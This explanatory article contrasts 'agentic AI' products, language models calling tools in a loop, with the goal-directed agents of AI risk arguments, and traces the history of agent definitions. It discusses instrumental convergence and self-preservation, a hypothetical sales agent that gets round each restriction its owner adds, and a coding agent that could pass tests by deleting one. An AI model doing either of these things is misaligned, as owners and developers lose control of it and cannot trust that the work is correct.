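# "Agentic AI" as a product label and goal-directed agency in AI risk arguments

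## What "agent" means in products and in risk arguments

In the software industry, an AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, operates other software to finish a job. It may search the web, edit files, run code or send messages, and it chooses the order of these steps as it goes. Vendors sell such programs as "agentic AI". Writers on the risks of advanced AI use "agent" more abstractly, to mean a system that chooses its actions because they bring about some outcome. One of their best-known arguments is that sufficiently capable agents of this kind would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. Whether the programs on sale are agents in this second sense is a factual question that the shared label doesn't settle.

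The AI industry uses "agent" loosely. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic conceded in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that the term has no agreed definition. The programmer Simon Willison, in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), recalls collecting 211 definitions on Twitter, which a language model then sorted into 13 groups. Joe Beda, in *I counted nine kinds of agents* (2026), describes a meeting in which two people used the word with clearly different meanings. Nobody remarked on it, and both left thinking they had agreed. As early as 1994, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term (reprinted in Willison 2024). Bent, in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), thought that it had.

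### Three senses of the word

"Agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive, and in the widest sense an agent is anything that does something, as when bleach is called a whitening agent. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) describes the simplest artificial agent as having sensors, a process that determines its next action (which can be a pure reflex), and a means of acting on its surroundings. Even a thermostat fits this description, so very little follows from knowing that something is an agent in this sense.

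An estate agent is an agent in a narrower sense, someone who acts on behalf of another person. That person, here the owner of the house, is called the *principal*. Lawyers and economists use "agent" in this sense and judge an agent by how well she serves the principal's purposes.

"Agent" can mean something that pursues an outcome of its own rather than acting on anyone's behalf. A fox outside a henhouse is an agent in this sense. To reach the hen, it tries the door, then the wire, then digs, looking for another route whenever one is blocked.

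An agent can pursue an outcome "of its own" even if that outcome came from outside the agent. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Programmers might well have given the AI that goal, but it is the AI's own in the sense that it governs what the AI does.

One person can be an agent in all of these senses. An estate agent shows a house on the seller's behalf, but she also wants her commission, which may lead her to encourage the seller to accept a low first offer. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and it arises because a person can act for someone else and still have aims of her own.

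Academic philosophers often define "agent" more strictly still. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed philosophical work on AI agents for an audience of software engineers, and caution that philosophers tie agency to intention and to the mental states that cause an action. The argument about AI and power does not require such a strict definition.

### The product agent

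A *product agent* is software in which a language model chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. A tool is any function the model can request, such as a web search, a database query, or a command that sends an email. The model writes a request, ordinary code around the model (the *scaffold*) carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as further text, which it uses to write the next request. This cycle is the *agent loop*. Hannah Moran of Anthropic described agents as "models using tools in a loop" at a developer workshop that Willison (2025) attended.

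Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who asks Claude, the company's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model plans the steps (transcribe each photograph, extract the amount and vendor, choose a category, file the claim) and works through them. Then the expenses system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. A fixed script with no branch for that case would stop with an error. The product agent can instead ask the user whether to fetch the expense policy, read it, revise the plan and carry on.

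All of this fits the plain sense of "one who acts", but most vendors also mean one who acts for someone else, as an estate agent does. OpenAI's press material from October 2025, which Willison quotes, describes an agent as a system that can do work independently "on behalf of the user". *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, which describes agents as planning and acting over multiple steps towards a goal that the user defines.

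The terms "goal" and "goal-directed" appear in both product definitions and risk arguments, so they don't show which sense of "agent" a writer has in mind. Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", but he explains that the last phrase signals a stopping condition, meaning that the loop ends when the job is done. He considered specifying a goal "set by a user" but left that out because in some products one language model sets the task for another. Software engineers also use "goal-directed", an adjective common in the risk literature. Cheong and colleagues quote a 2027 engineering workshop whose organisers list "goal-directed autonomy" among the marks of agentic systems.

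Benthall and Clark call the industry sense of "agent" "far more prosaic and watered down" than the one in other scientific literature. Developers often split a job among several model calls and call the result a "multi-agent system". Benthall and Clark regard this as, in some respects, ordinary software architecture, like breaking a program into subroutines, and they see no resulting difference in motivation or goal-orientation.

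### The goal-directed agent

A *goal-directed agent* is a system that selects actions because they bring about an outcome it favours, across varied circumstances. This is the sense of "agent" that matters in arguments about AI and power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes goal-directedness in terms of behaviour, as consistently steering towards a particular target despite obstacles. A chess program does this when it moves reliably towards checkmate whatever its opponent tries, and we can say so without supposing that the program *wants* to win.

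There is a mathematical ideal behind the idea, the Bellman equation, which both economists and AI researchers use:

$$V(x) = \max_{a}\{F(x,a) + \beta V(T(x,a))\}$$

The value *V* of a situation *x* is the highest total that any available action *a* can achieve. That total is the immediate reward *F(x, a)* plus the value of the next situation, *T(x, a)*, discounted by the factor *β* because it comes later. An agent that always takes the action with the highest total does as well as possible, as measured by *F*.

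Benthall and Clark point out that there are many trivial ways to satisfy the equation. By their reading, even a chatbot tuned on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down is already an agent, since the tuning gradually pushes it towards answers that users like. So it does not help much to learn that a system can be described as maximising some quantity. The clause about varied circumstances rules out more systems. The fox counts as an agent because it goes on to the wire when the door is shut.

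*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and continued operation, and would therefore tend to pursue them. Bostrom gives self-preservation as an example. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent continues to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it does not value its own survival.

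Money works in much the same way. In a review of arguments for catastrophic risk in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) give the example of a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. They call subgoals of this sort "power-seeking". The thesis applies to many goals but not all, and they note that resources would hardly help with the goal of doing nothing. Arguing from the thesis to a catastrophe also takes several more steps.

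Even writers who worry about such systems do not think agency alone makes them dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that agency "isn't inherently risky" and that the danger comes from combining it with other capabilities. It also uses "agentic AI" for systems that pursue outcomes, the same term that appears in vendors' brochures.

### From "agent" to "seeks power"

*Equivocation* means using one word in two senses in an argument, so that the premises do not connect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a stock example: death is the end of life, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means cessation in the first premise and purpose in the second.

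The version that concerns AI products also takes three lines:

1. Agents tend to seek power.
2. This product is an agent.
3. So this product tends to seek power.

The meaning of "agent" changes between line 1 and line 2. Line 1 is a rough statement of instrumental convergence, and whatever support it has comes from reasoning about goal-directed agents. Line 2 is true because the product is a language model that calls tools in a loop. With both meanings written out, the argument is that goal-directed agents tend to seek power, this product is a product agent, and so this product tends to seek power. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two premises are about different kinds of agent.

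Using "agent" in one sense throughout reconnects the two lines but leaves one of them unsupported. If it means product agent, line 1 becomes the claim that software which calls tools in a loop tends to seek power, and Bostrom's reasoning does not support that. If it means goal-directed agent, line 2 needs evidence about how the product selects its actions, which neither the label nor the architecture provides.

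Few people would write the argument out this plainly. The shift in meaning is more likely to happen over the course of a conversation, much as it did in Beda's meeting, or between a headline and a later paragraph. A logic guide from Palomar College explains that such an argument is appealing because its premises seem true and its form seems valid, so it would be good reasoning if the meaning didn't shift.

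### From "ordinary software" to "no danger"

People who know how the products work may be more tempted by a mirror image of this argument:

1. This product is a language model, a loop and some tools.
2. Such things have no goals.
3. So it cannot be dangerous in the way described.

The investor Marc Andreessen gave a general form of it in 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot. In a manifesto quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote, "AI doesn’t want, it doesn’t have goals, it doesn’t want to kill you". He added that an AI will no more come alive than a toaster will.

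Engineers sometimes express the attitude behind line 2 without drawing any conclusion about safety from it. In *Clanker* (2026), Armin Ronacher says he prefers "clanker" to "agent" because it creates distance from something that is just a machine, not a person or co-worker. Willison observes that humans can form their own goals and intentions and take accountability for acting on them, and that AI agents can do "nothing of the sort". He was arguing against replacing staff with software, and his point has some force there.

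Line 1 is roughly right as a list of parts. The first problem is the word "goals" in line 2, which is most plausible if it means the human kind, something a person feels or has decided on. Instrumental convergence requires only the thin kind that the chess program has. Bales and colleagues state that the power-seeking argument does not assume that AI systems will become conscious, acquire personhood or have humanlike beliefs and desires. Even if Andreessen is right about toasters and coming alive, that does not settle whether a given system steers reliably towards some outcome.

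A loop and an email tool have no goals, but it takes a further argument to show that a trained model running inside the loop with those tools has none either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the fallacy of composition to assume that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. For example, excellent researchers can make a poor team if they cannot work together.

Line 3 is narrower than "safe", because a system can fail without having a goal of its own. For example, Anthropic warns that its agents can misread what a user intends or follow malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email.

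### When both senses are true

A product agent can also be a goal-directed agent. For example, training might lead the model in a sales product to choose whatever raises the monthly sales figure and to find a way round each restriction its owner adds. Such a product calls tools in a loop, acts for a principal, and behaves like the fox. Line 3 of the power-seeking argument might then be true of it, although the three lines would still be a bad reason for believing so. A goal-directed agent also need not be a product agent, since a chess engine steers towards checkmate without containing a language model.

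Some developers have deliberately tried to build products that are agents in both senses. Bales and colleagues cite Auto-GPT, an early assistant that gave ChatGPT internet access and other ways to interact, as an attempt to supply the structure that goals require. They add that goal pursuit might also emerge in training without anybody intending it, because systems that pursue goals competently are useful for complex work. They contrast this with Eric Drexler's argument that advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable, a dispute that a definition can't settle.

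Philosophers usually treat equivocation as a fallacy, but Stoneham (2003) argues in *On equivocation* that a person who equivocates makes an epistemological error rather than a logical one. On either account, pointing out the ambiguity removes a reason for believing the conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false. Pointing out a change in the sense of "agent" therefore does not show that the product is harmless, and pointing out a change in the sense of "goals" does not show that the product is pursuing anything.

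## How the word "agent" moved from AI textbooks to software products

According to Bent, the first indexed AI publication to contain the word "agent" dates from 1973, and the word there covers nearly everything inside a computer program. Carl Hewitt and his collaborators wanted a single concept for all of a program's parts, and they chose the *actor*. *Actor Induction and Meta-evaluation* (Hewitt, Bishop and colleagues) describes an actor as "an active agent which plays a role on cue" according to a script. It lists functions, data structures and even numbers among the things to be treated as actors. *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) adds that nobody can determine whether a given object is "really" a list, a function or a process.

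As a definition of "agent", Hewitt's description of an actor would include everything, even the number seven. He did not need to exclude anything, because he was proposing a way to organise programs. His actors also act "on cue", unlike most later agents, whose designers wanted them to act without waiting for one.

### Software agents in the 1990s

In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) recall that mainstream AI researchers gave little thought to building agents until the mid to late 1980s, after which the subject became fashionable. They cite a British newspaper's 1992 prediction that agent-based computing would be the next major breakthrough in software, and a consultancy's forecast of a $3.5 billion industry by 2000. They also imagine a digital assistant that learns by email that a conference has accepted its owner's paper and starts looking into travel without being asked,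 an example a vendor could use today.

Researchers disagreed about which programs to call agents. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser collected about a dozen definitions and repeatedly asked whether a payroll program would meet them.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab defined autonomous agents as systems that inhabit a complex, dynamic environment, sense and act in it autonomously, and so achieve the goals or tasks their designers gave them. Her definition excluded programs that work in simple, unchanging environments, though Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether it excluded a payroll program. IBM's definition was closer to the everyday sense of an agent as someone who acts for another, such as an estate agent. An IBM agent carried out operations on behalf of a user or another program, with some independence and some knowledge of what the user wanted.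 Franklin and Graesser wondered whether "some degree of independence" covered a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month.

In 1994, the developers of KidSim, an Apple tool with which children could build simulations, defined an agent as "a persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose". The word "persistent" excluded subroutines, which are small pieces of code that run only when a program calls them. The requirement of a specific purpose excluded large applications with many functions, and would presumably also exclude the general-purpose assistants now on sale. Yet in the same year Genesereth and Ketchpel wrote that agents "can be as simple as subroutines", a remark that Wooldridge and Jennings quote.

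One program from this period, the *softbot*, does look like a direct ancestor of the product agent. Oren Etzioni and colleagues built softbots as software robots that issued commands to a computer and interpreted the output. A softbot acted through Unix commands such as `mv`, which moves a file, and sensed through commands such as `ls`, which lists the files in a directory. Today's coding agents work in much the same cycle, with a language model choosing the commands.

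### Russell and Norvig's textbook definition

The most influential definition came from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which 200 colleges and universities were using in 1995. By the book's definition, an agent is whatever we can regard as using sensors to perceive an environment and effectors to change it. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent, including a payroll program.

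Russell and Norvig described their notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that sorts the world into agents and everything else. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, similarly call an agent a physical entity "that we wish to view in terms of its perceptions and actions". They apply the idea to an automated mail-sorting facility, where using the word "agent" is a choice about how to study the facility. A later textbook, *Foundations of Computational Agents*, counts worms, thermostats, companies and countries as agents. According to its chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, even whether an agent has preferences is "a modeling assumption", and a researcher may sensibly treat a dog as purposive in one application and not in another.

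Within this wide class Russell and Norvig did draw distinctions. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, summarises their five designs:

- A simple reflex agent follows rules of the form "if this, do that" and has no memory.
- A model-based agent also keeps a record of the state of its surroundings.
- A goal-based agent searches for actions that would achieve an objective.
- A utility-based agent compares outcomes and picks the one it ranks highest.
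- A learning agent improves with experience.

The goal-directed agents in AI risk arguments resemble the textbook's goal-based and utility-based agents. A reflex agent also meets the textbook's definition of an agent, but its design includes no representation of a preferred outcome.

People who cite Russell and Norvig's textbook sometimes have a stricter definition of "agent" in mind. According to Bent, the 1995 edition lists an agent's traits as operating autonomously, perceiving, persisting over a long period, adapting to change, and creating and pursuing goals. Benthall and Clark draw much the same list from the textbook. But the sentence that Franklin and Graesser quote from page 33 of the 1995 edition mentions only perceiving and acting. A thermostat fits that description, though it does not create goals. The phrase "an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense" is therefore ambiguous unless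 the writer specifies which definition is meant.

### Weak and strong notions of agency

Hewitt, who invented the actor model, later remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed his field just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed AI. Wooldridge and Jennings tried to answer it by separating two uses of the word.

Their *weak notion* of an agent has four parts. An agent is autonomous, meaning that it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its own actions. It has social ability, meaning that it communicates with other agents in some kind of language. It is reactive, meaning that it responds in good time to changes in its surroundings. It is also "pro-active", which they explain as goal-directed behaviour that takes the initiative. A background process on a computer could meet this definition, but a thermostat does not because it has no such language.

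The *strong notion*, which they found mostly among AI researchers, requires these properties and also that designers describe or build the agent using concepts we normally apply to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. A few researchers had even considered emotional agents.

Describing software in this way can look like a category mistake, and Wooldridge and Jennings took the worry seriously. They borrowed an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who noted that a light switch can coherently be treated as a very cooperative agent. On this description, the switch transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to, and we flick it to communicate what we want. The description is consistent with the switch's behaviour, but it is useless because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply.

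They concluded that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires terms such as belief and desire. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had named this way of explaining behaviour the *intentional stance*. The test excludes the light switch, but which systems it includes depends partly on who is describing them. Even an engineer with a complete technical account of a computer would not use it to explain why a menu appears when someone clicks an icon. By this standard, a system could stop being an agent because somebody found a simpler description that didn't mention beliefs or desires.

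Wooldridge and Jennings also listed some optional attributes of agents, including *benevolence* and *rationality*. Benevolence is the assumption that an agent will always try to do what others ask of it, and rationality is roughly the assumption that it will act to achieve its own goals. Buyers of product agents hope for benevolence, while the argument about power starts from rationality. Wooldridge and Jennings listed the two separately in 1995, and a researcher could assume either one without the other.

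In this survey, they warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term and that abuse of the word would confuse researchers. They also thought disagreement over the definition need not matter much as long as people were building useful applications. Bent credits them with the first account of agency as a spectrum, although they describe two usages of the word, with no scale between them.

### A thermostat, a payroll program and a spell checker

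Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses that environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Its actions must also affect what it senses later.

A thermostat meets every condition in Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, and so does a bacterium. The thermostat runs continuously, sensing a room's temperature and switching the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. Its agenda can be one that somebody else designed into it, so keeping a room at 20 degrees counts. Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat qualifies, observing that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes".

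The payroll program fails on two counts. One could say it senses the world through its input and acts on it by issuing payments, but those payments do not normally affect what it reads next. It also lacks continuity over time, because it runs once and then, in their phrase, "goes into a coma" until someone runs it again.

A spell checker may or may not be an agent. One that checks a finished document on request is like the payroll program, but Franklin and Graesser thought one that corrects mistakes as a person types "might well be an agent". Both do the same job, perhaps with the same dictionary. The difference is that the second keeps running, and its later work is affected by its earlier corrections.

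Under their definition, whether something is an agent also depends on its surroundings, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room. They admitted that the definition covers a very large class ("no doubt it's too large to be useful as is") and proposed to narrow it by adding properties such as learning, mobility or communication, depending on the purpose. Their classification of software agents included computer viruses.

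The test still works well on language models. A model that answers one question and stops is much like the payroll program. The same model in an agent loop, where each action changes its next input, is more like the spell checker that runs as someone types. The loop can therefore turn a program into an agent in Franklin and Graesser's sense, which is broad enough to include a thermostat.

### The rational agent and the learning agent

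Alongside their broad definition, Russell and Norvig had a narrower concept, the *rational agent*, which acts to achieve the best expected outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguished possible goals for AI by whether systems should think or act, and whether they should be measured against human beings or an ideal of rationality. Russell and Norvig chose systems that act rationally.

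The ideal was older than AI. Russell and Subramanian trace it from Aristotle's ethics to the decision theory of Frank Ramsey (1931) and of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1947). In that theory, a rational agent always acts to maximise its *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent believes each one to be. Economists used this as an abstract model of market participants. In 1958, the AI pioneer John McCarthy had introduced a simpler, logical standard: an agent should take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. But few actions have guaranteed results, and expected utility also lets an agent compare actions whose outcomes are uncertain. An idealised agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, under one fixed ranking of outcomes, is a *utility maximiser*.

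Russell's formal version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it, is this:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}, U)$$

Here *f* is an agent function, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of perceptions. Running the agent in an environment produces a sequence of states, which the performance measure *U* scores. *V* is the expected score of *f* across a class of environments **E**. The perfectly rational agent is the function with the highest expected score. In chess, if *U* gives a point for a win, this function would play flawlessly.

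Russell and Subramanian stress that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program that worked out the right move in full might need 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. They proposed a more modest standard, *bounded optimality*, which replaces the best conceivable function with the best program *P* that a given machine *M* can run:

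$$P_{\text{opt},M} = \arg\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(M)} V(\text{Agent}(P, M), \mathbf{E}, U)$$

In both formulas, *U* can be the assessor's measure alone. An engineer can use it to grade a mail-sorting machine that contains no representation of a score, and in a simple enough environment a few reflexes might earn the maximum. A system can therefore score well on *U* without choosing actions because they score well on a measure of its own, and the risk arguments need something closer to that kind of choice. The difference shrinks as the environments become more varied, since a machine that scored near the maximum across thousands of unfamiliar situations would behave much as if it were pursuing *U*, whatever its internal workings.

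Researchers in *reinforcement learning* gave "agent" a more specific meaning. In their experiments, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to gain more reward in future. The agent is the part that chooses and learns, and everything it interacts with is its environment. In Bent's paraphrase of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the agent can sense the state of its environment to some extent, act to change that state, and pursue goals related to it, and it should also learn from its own experience.

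An ordinary thermostat is not an agent in this sense because it learns nothing, but a program that learned hide-and-seek by trial and error is. This is the technical sense closest to the goal-directed agent, since the reward ranks outcomes and training favours behaviour that leads to the higher-ranked ones. However, the reward describes how the program was trained, and the finished program might have learned to pursue something that merely coincided with reward, such as reaching a particular corner of the playing field where it often won.

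### "Agentic"

Psychologists had meanwhile given "agentic" two nearly opposite meanings. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Milgram said those who obeyed were in an "agentic state", in which a person sees herself as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for what she does.

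In *Social Foundations of Thought and Action* (1986), as Botti recounts, Albert Bandura used "agentic" to refer to people's capacity to act intentionally, make decisions and exercise control over their surroundings. Milgram had used the word for people who hand control to an authority, drawing on the sense of "agent" as someone who acts for another. Bandura had in mind someone who acts on their own purposes.

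Botti traces the word's history through Bandura and omits Milgram, which fits how most people in AI now use it. In Milgram's sense, a perfectly agentic AI would carry out orders and feel no responsibility for doing so. Vendors want some of both senses, in a product that takes initiative and does what its owner wants.

According to Bent, researchers first used language models as components of agents, either to plan for another controller or to supply the language in a simulated community resembling the game *The Sims*. Later, the model itself chose the actions. Auto-GPT, an early assistant built around ChatGPT, popularized this idea in 2023. A user typed in an objective, and the program repeatedly prompted the model to work out and carry out the next step.

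*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) treats language-model agents as a third stage in the history of the concept. Symbolic agents, the first stage, followed rules and logic that programmers wrote by hand. Reinforcement-learning agents, the second, learned by trial and error, often very successfully, but usually for one task at a time. Developers of language-model agents start from a system that already has broad knowledge, and spend their effort on prompts, tools and the code that connects them.

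This also changes what people mean by an agent's goal. In a symbolic agent the goal might be a formula in the program, and in reinforcement learning it is usually the reward. For a language-model agent it is often a sentence that somebody typed, such as "book me a flight to Lisbon". The sentence gives the program a task, but how firmly the program pursues that task, and whether it pursues anything else, depends on what the model learned in training and on the code around it.

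With so many designs in use, it became hard to say which systems counted as agents. In 2024, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng argued for placing them on a spectrum. In a post that Bent quotes, he wrote that a model prompted once is clearly not an agent, while a system that takes high-level instructions, plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is, with a "gray zone" in between. The adjective "agentic" suits that gray zone because a developer can call a system somewhat agentic without settling whether it is an agent.

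Ng's examples differ in how many steps the program takes and how much it decides for itself. Engineers can sensibly grade programs on both, but neither is the same as favouring an outcome.

### Has the word been diluted?

Bent thinks that all this has left "agent" too vague to be useful, citing two papers from one AI conference in 2024. One describes a hierarchy of language models that makes medical decisions. The other describes programs trained by reinforcement learning to play hide-and-seek and find treasure. Both papers have "agent" in the title, but their methods have almost nothing in common. Bent worries that competing benchmarks for "agents" rest on different assumptions about what an agent is, and that loose definitions spread from researchers and companies to policymakers. To address this, Bent proposes a set of minimum requirements and a graded scale.

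The complaint about confusion is convincing, but the record gives little support for the idea that "agent" once had a strong meaning, as "diluted" implies. In 1973 the word could cover a number, and the textbook definition of 1995 could cover every program. Bent also quotes a 1999 textbook's statement that there was no universally accepted definition. The bigger change is in how people use the word. Russell and Norvig offered it as a way of looking at systems, so it hardly mattered that a thermostat qualified, but on a product page it is a claim about what the customer is getting.

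Botti objects instead that the field already had good definitions and newcomers are ignoring them. On this view, "agentic AI" is largely a new label for intelligent agents, and "multiagentic" for multi-agent systems, in which several agents cooperate or compete. The danger is that developers will spend years solving problems that others have already worked on. In 1996, an international body began issuing standards for communication between agents, and researchers went on to study how agents could negotiate, assign tasks by auction and decide which other agents to trust.

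Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over. Arunkumar and colleagues argue that language-model agents differ in important ways from both earlier kinds, because they can often take on unfamiliar tasks with little or no special training. Benthall and Clark also call today's systems "something new", but they see the novelty mainly in how firms deliver software. Botti's case is strongest on coordination, since two programs that must divide up a job face much the same problem whether they run on logic or on a language model. It is weaker on ability, since the softbots of 1994 could list and move files but could not find a bug in an unfamiliar codebase.

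Botti wants developers to return to the established meaning of "intelligent agent", an autonomous system that perceives its surroundings and acts to achieve its goals. Botti's example is a thermostat, which "decides" whether the room has reached the set temperature and turns the heater on or off. The definition therefore includes simple devices, though it sounds close to the goal-directed agent of the risk arguments.

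## How an AI agent product works

A thermostat and a coding agent both sense and act repeatedly. An engineer sets the thermostat's response to each reading in advance. In a product agent, a language model chooses the action at every step by writing text, and ordinary code handles the sensing and carries out the action.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so the code around it, often called a scaffold, has to carry out its requests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides this code into a "harness", which runs the loop, and a "scaffold", which supplies tools and memory. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses "scaffold" for both on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

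A run begins when the scaffold puts together a text for the model, containing standing instructions from the company behind the product, a description of each tool, and the user's request. Each description gives the tool's name, its purpose, and the inputs it requires. If the next step needs a tool, the model's reply contains a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text such as `read_file("dates.py")`. If its rules permit the call, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model.

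In simplified form, the program looks like this:

```
context = instructions + tool_descriptions + user_request

repeat up to 50 times:
    reply = model(context)
    context = context + reply

    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply          # finished, or asking the user something

    if the rules allow the tool call:
        result = run(tool call)
    else:
        result = "permission denied"

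    context = context + result

return "stopped: step limit reached"
```

Every line except the call to `model` is ordinary code. The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold resends the growing transcript each time. Willison considers this transcript a basic short-term memory.

How well the loop works depends on both the code and the model. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a coding agent that made mistakes with file locations after it moved out of the project's main folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only full file paths, and the mistakes stopped. But Reid and colleagues point out that good tools are not enough. Much of the recent improvement in agents comes from developers training the models themselves to make plans and use tools, with rewards for results that a computer can check.

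### A coding agent fixes a failing test

Suppose a program contains a function, `is_leap`, that should check whether a year is a leap year but returns "true" for any year divisible by 4. A test runs the function on a few known years and fails because it returns "true" for 1900, which was not a leap year. The developer pastes the error message into a coding agent and types, "Fix this." The run might go as follows.

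| Turn | What the model decides | What ordinary code decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To read `dates.py` before changing anything | The file is inside the project folder, so the scaffold returns its contents |
| 2 | To change the rule so that it excludes years divisible by 100 | Edits need approval, so the scaffold shows the change to the developer and saves it when she agrees |
| 3 | To run the tests | The test program reports that 1900 now passes but 2000, which was a leap year, fails |
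| 4 | To add an exception for years divisible by 400 | The scaffold asks for approval again and saves the edit |
| 5 | To run the tests again | The test program reports that everything passes |
| 6 | To write a short summary, with no tool call | The reply contains no tool call, so the scaffold ends the run |

A good model would probably get the leap-year rule right the first time, but the mistake at turn 2 shows how the loop lets a model correct its errors. The scaffold contains nothing about leap years, and the model could check its edit only by asking for a test, so the information that corrected it came from running the code. Anthropic says agents do well at programming partly because automated tests give them objective results they can use to try again. There is no such test for a contract, and Reid and colleagues list law among the fields where agents struggle most, because only a qualified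 practitioner can check the work.

The model could also have removed the error at turn 4 by deleting the test line that mentions the year 2000. The final report would have been the same, with every test passing. Whether that would count as success depends on whether the goal was a passing test or a correct function, and the developer didn't specify which in the two-word request.

### Workflows and agents

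A programmer could instead handle the same job with a *workflow*, a script that doesn't let the model choose any of the steps. The script would always read the file named in the error message, ask the model for a corrected version, save it, run the tests and stop. In December 2024, Anthropic drew the distinction many engineers now use between workflows, which follow "predefined code paths", and agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". In the leap-year example, the workflow would have stopped after the first edit, with the test for 2000 still failing.

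Anthropic calls both kinds "agentic systems", so the adjective covers programs that the company doesn't regard as agents. It also advises developers to use the simplest design that works, which is often a single call to a model. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. If each step had a 99% chance of success and mistakes couldn't be repaired, a 100-step job would succeed about 37% of the time. The loop helps because it lets the model detect and repair some mistakes, as at turn 4.

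The boundary is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because some workflows also leave some choice of steps to a model. In one of Anthropic's workflow patterns, a central model breaks a task into parts that no programmer has listed in advance and hands them to other models. In another, one model writes a draft and a second model criticises it and may decide whether to do another round. Arunkumar and colleagues also describe a deliberate shift by developers towards mixed designs, in which the programmer sets the permitted stages and the points where a person must approve, and the model makes the smaller decisions within each stage.

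The distinction concerns who picks the next step, not whether anything in the system favours an outcome. A buyer can use it to catch agent washing, the sale of an old script or chatbot as an agent. Willison's definition of an agent, tools in a loop "to achieve a goal", seems closer to describing a system that favours an outcome, but by "goal" he meant that the loop eventually stops.

### Where a goal can sit

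Arunkumar and colleagues write the loop as a set of equations, of which these three matter most:

$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

$$Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t)$$

$$A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$$

At step *t*, the system updates its memory *M* with its current observation (*O*), its previous reasoning (*Z*) and the feedback from its last action (*E*). The model, whose trained parameters are *θ*, then writes new reasoning and chooses an action *A*. The symbol ∼ means that the model draws from a range of possible outputs, so it may act differently in two identical situations.

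These equations contain nothing like the reward *F* in the Bellman equation, which assigns a score to each action. Arunkumar and colleagues start from a standard mathematical model of decision-making that usually includes a reward, but their list of an agent's components leaves it out. A product agent can therefore run without any part that holds "the goal". If the system does pursue something, the source may be in the text that the model reads, in its parameters, or in the code that decides when to stop. Take a travel agent of the software kind, which a holiday company has built on another firm's model. It has at least five places for a goal:

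- The user's request, such as "find me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday".
- The operator's instructions. The *operator* is the holiday company, and its standing text might tell the model to favour partner airlines. The traveller may never see this text.
- The scaffold's stopping rule. The code might keep calling the model until the airline's website returns a booking number.
- Stored memory. A note from a trip last March might read "collects points with one airline", and the scaffold might add it to every new run.
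- Dispositions that training has put into the model, such as a tendency to follow instructions, or to finish a job when it would be better to ask.

If the program books a flight that isn't the cheapest, it might have followed the operator's instructions or an outdated note, or the model might have a habit of taking the first acceptable option. "The agent wanted the more expensive flight" fits all three explanations, but they put the responsibility on different people. The holiday company can quickly rewrite its instructions, and the traveller can delete the note. Neither can easily remove a habit that the model acquired in training, and that habit would also affect every other product built on the model.

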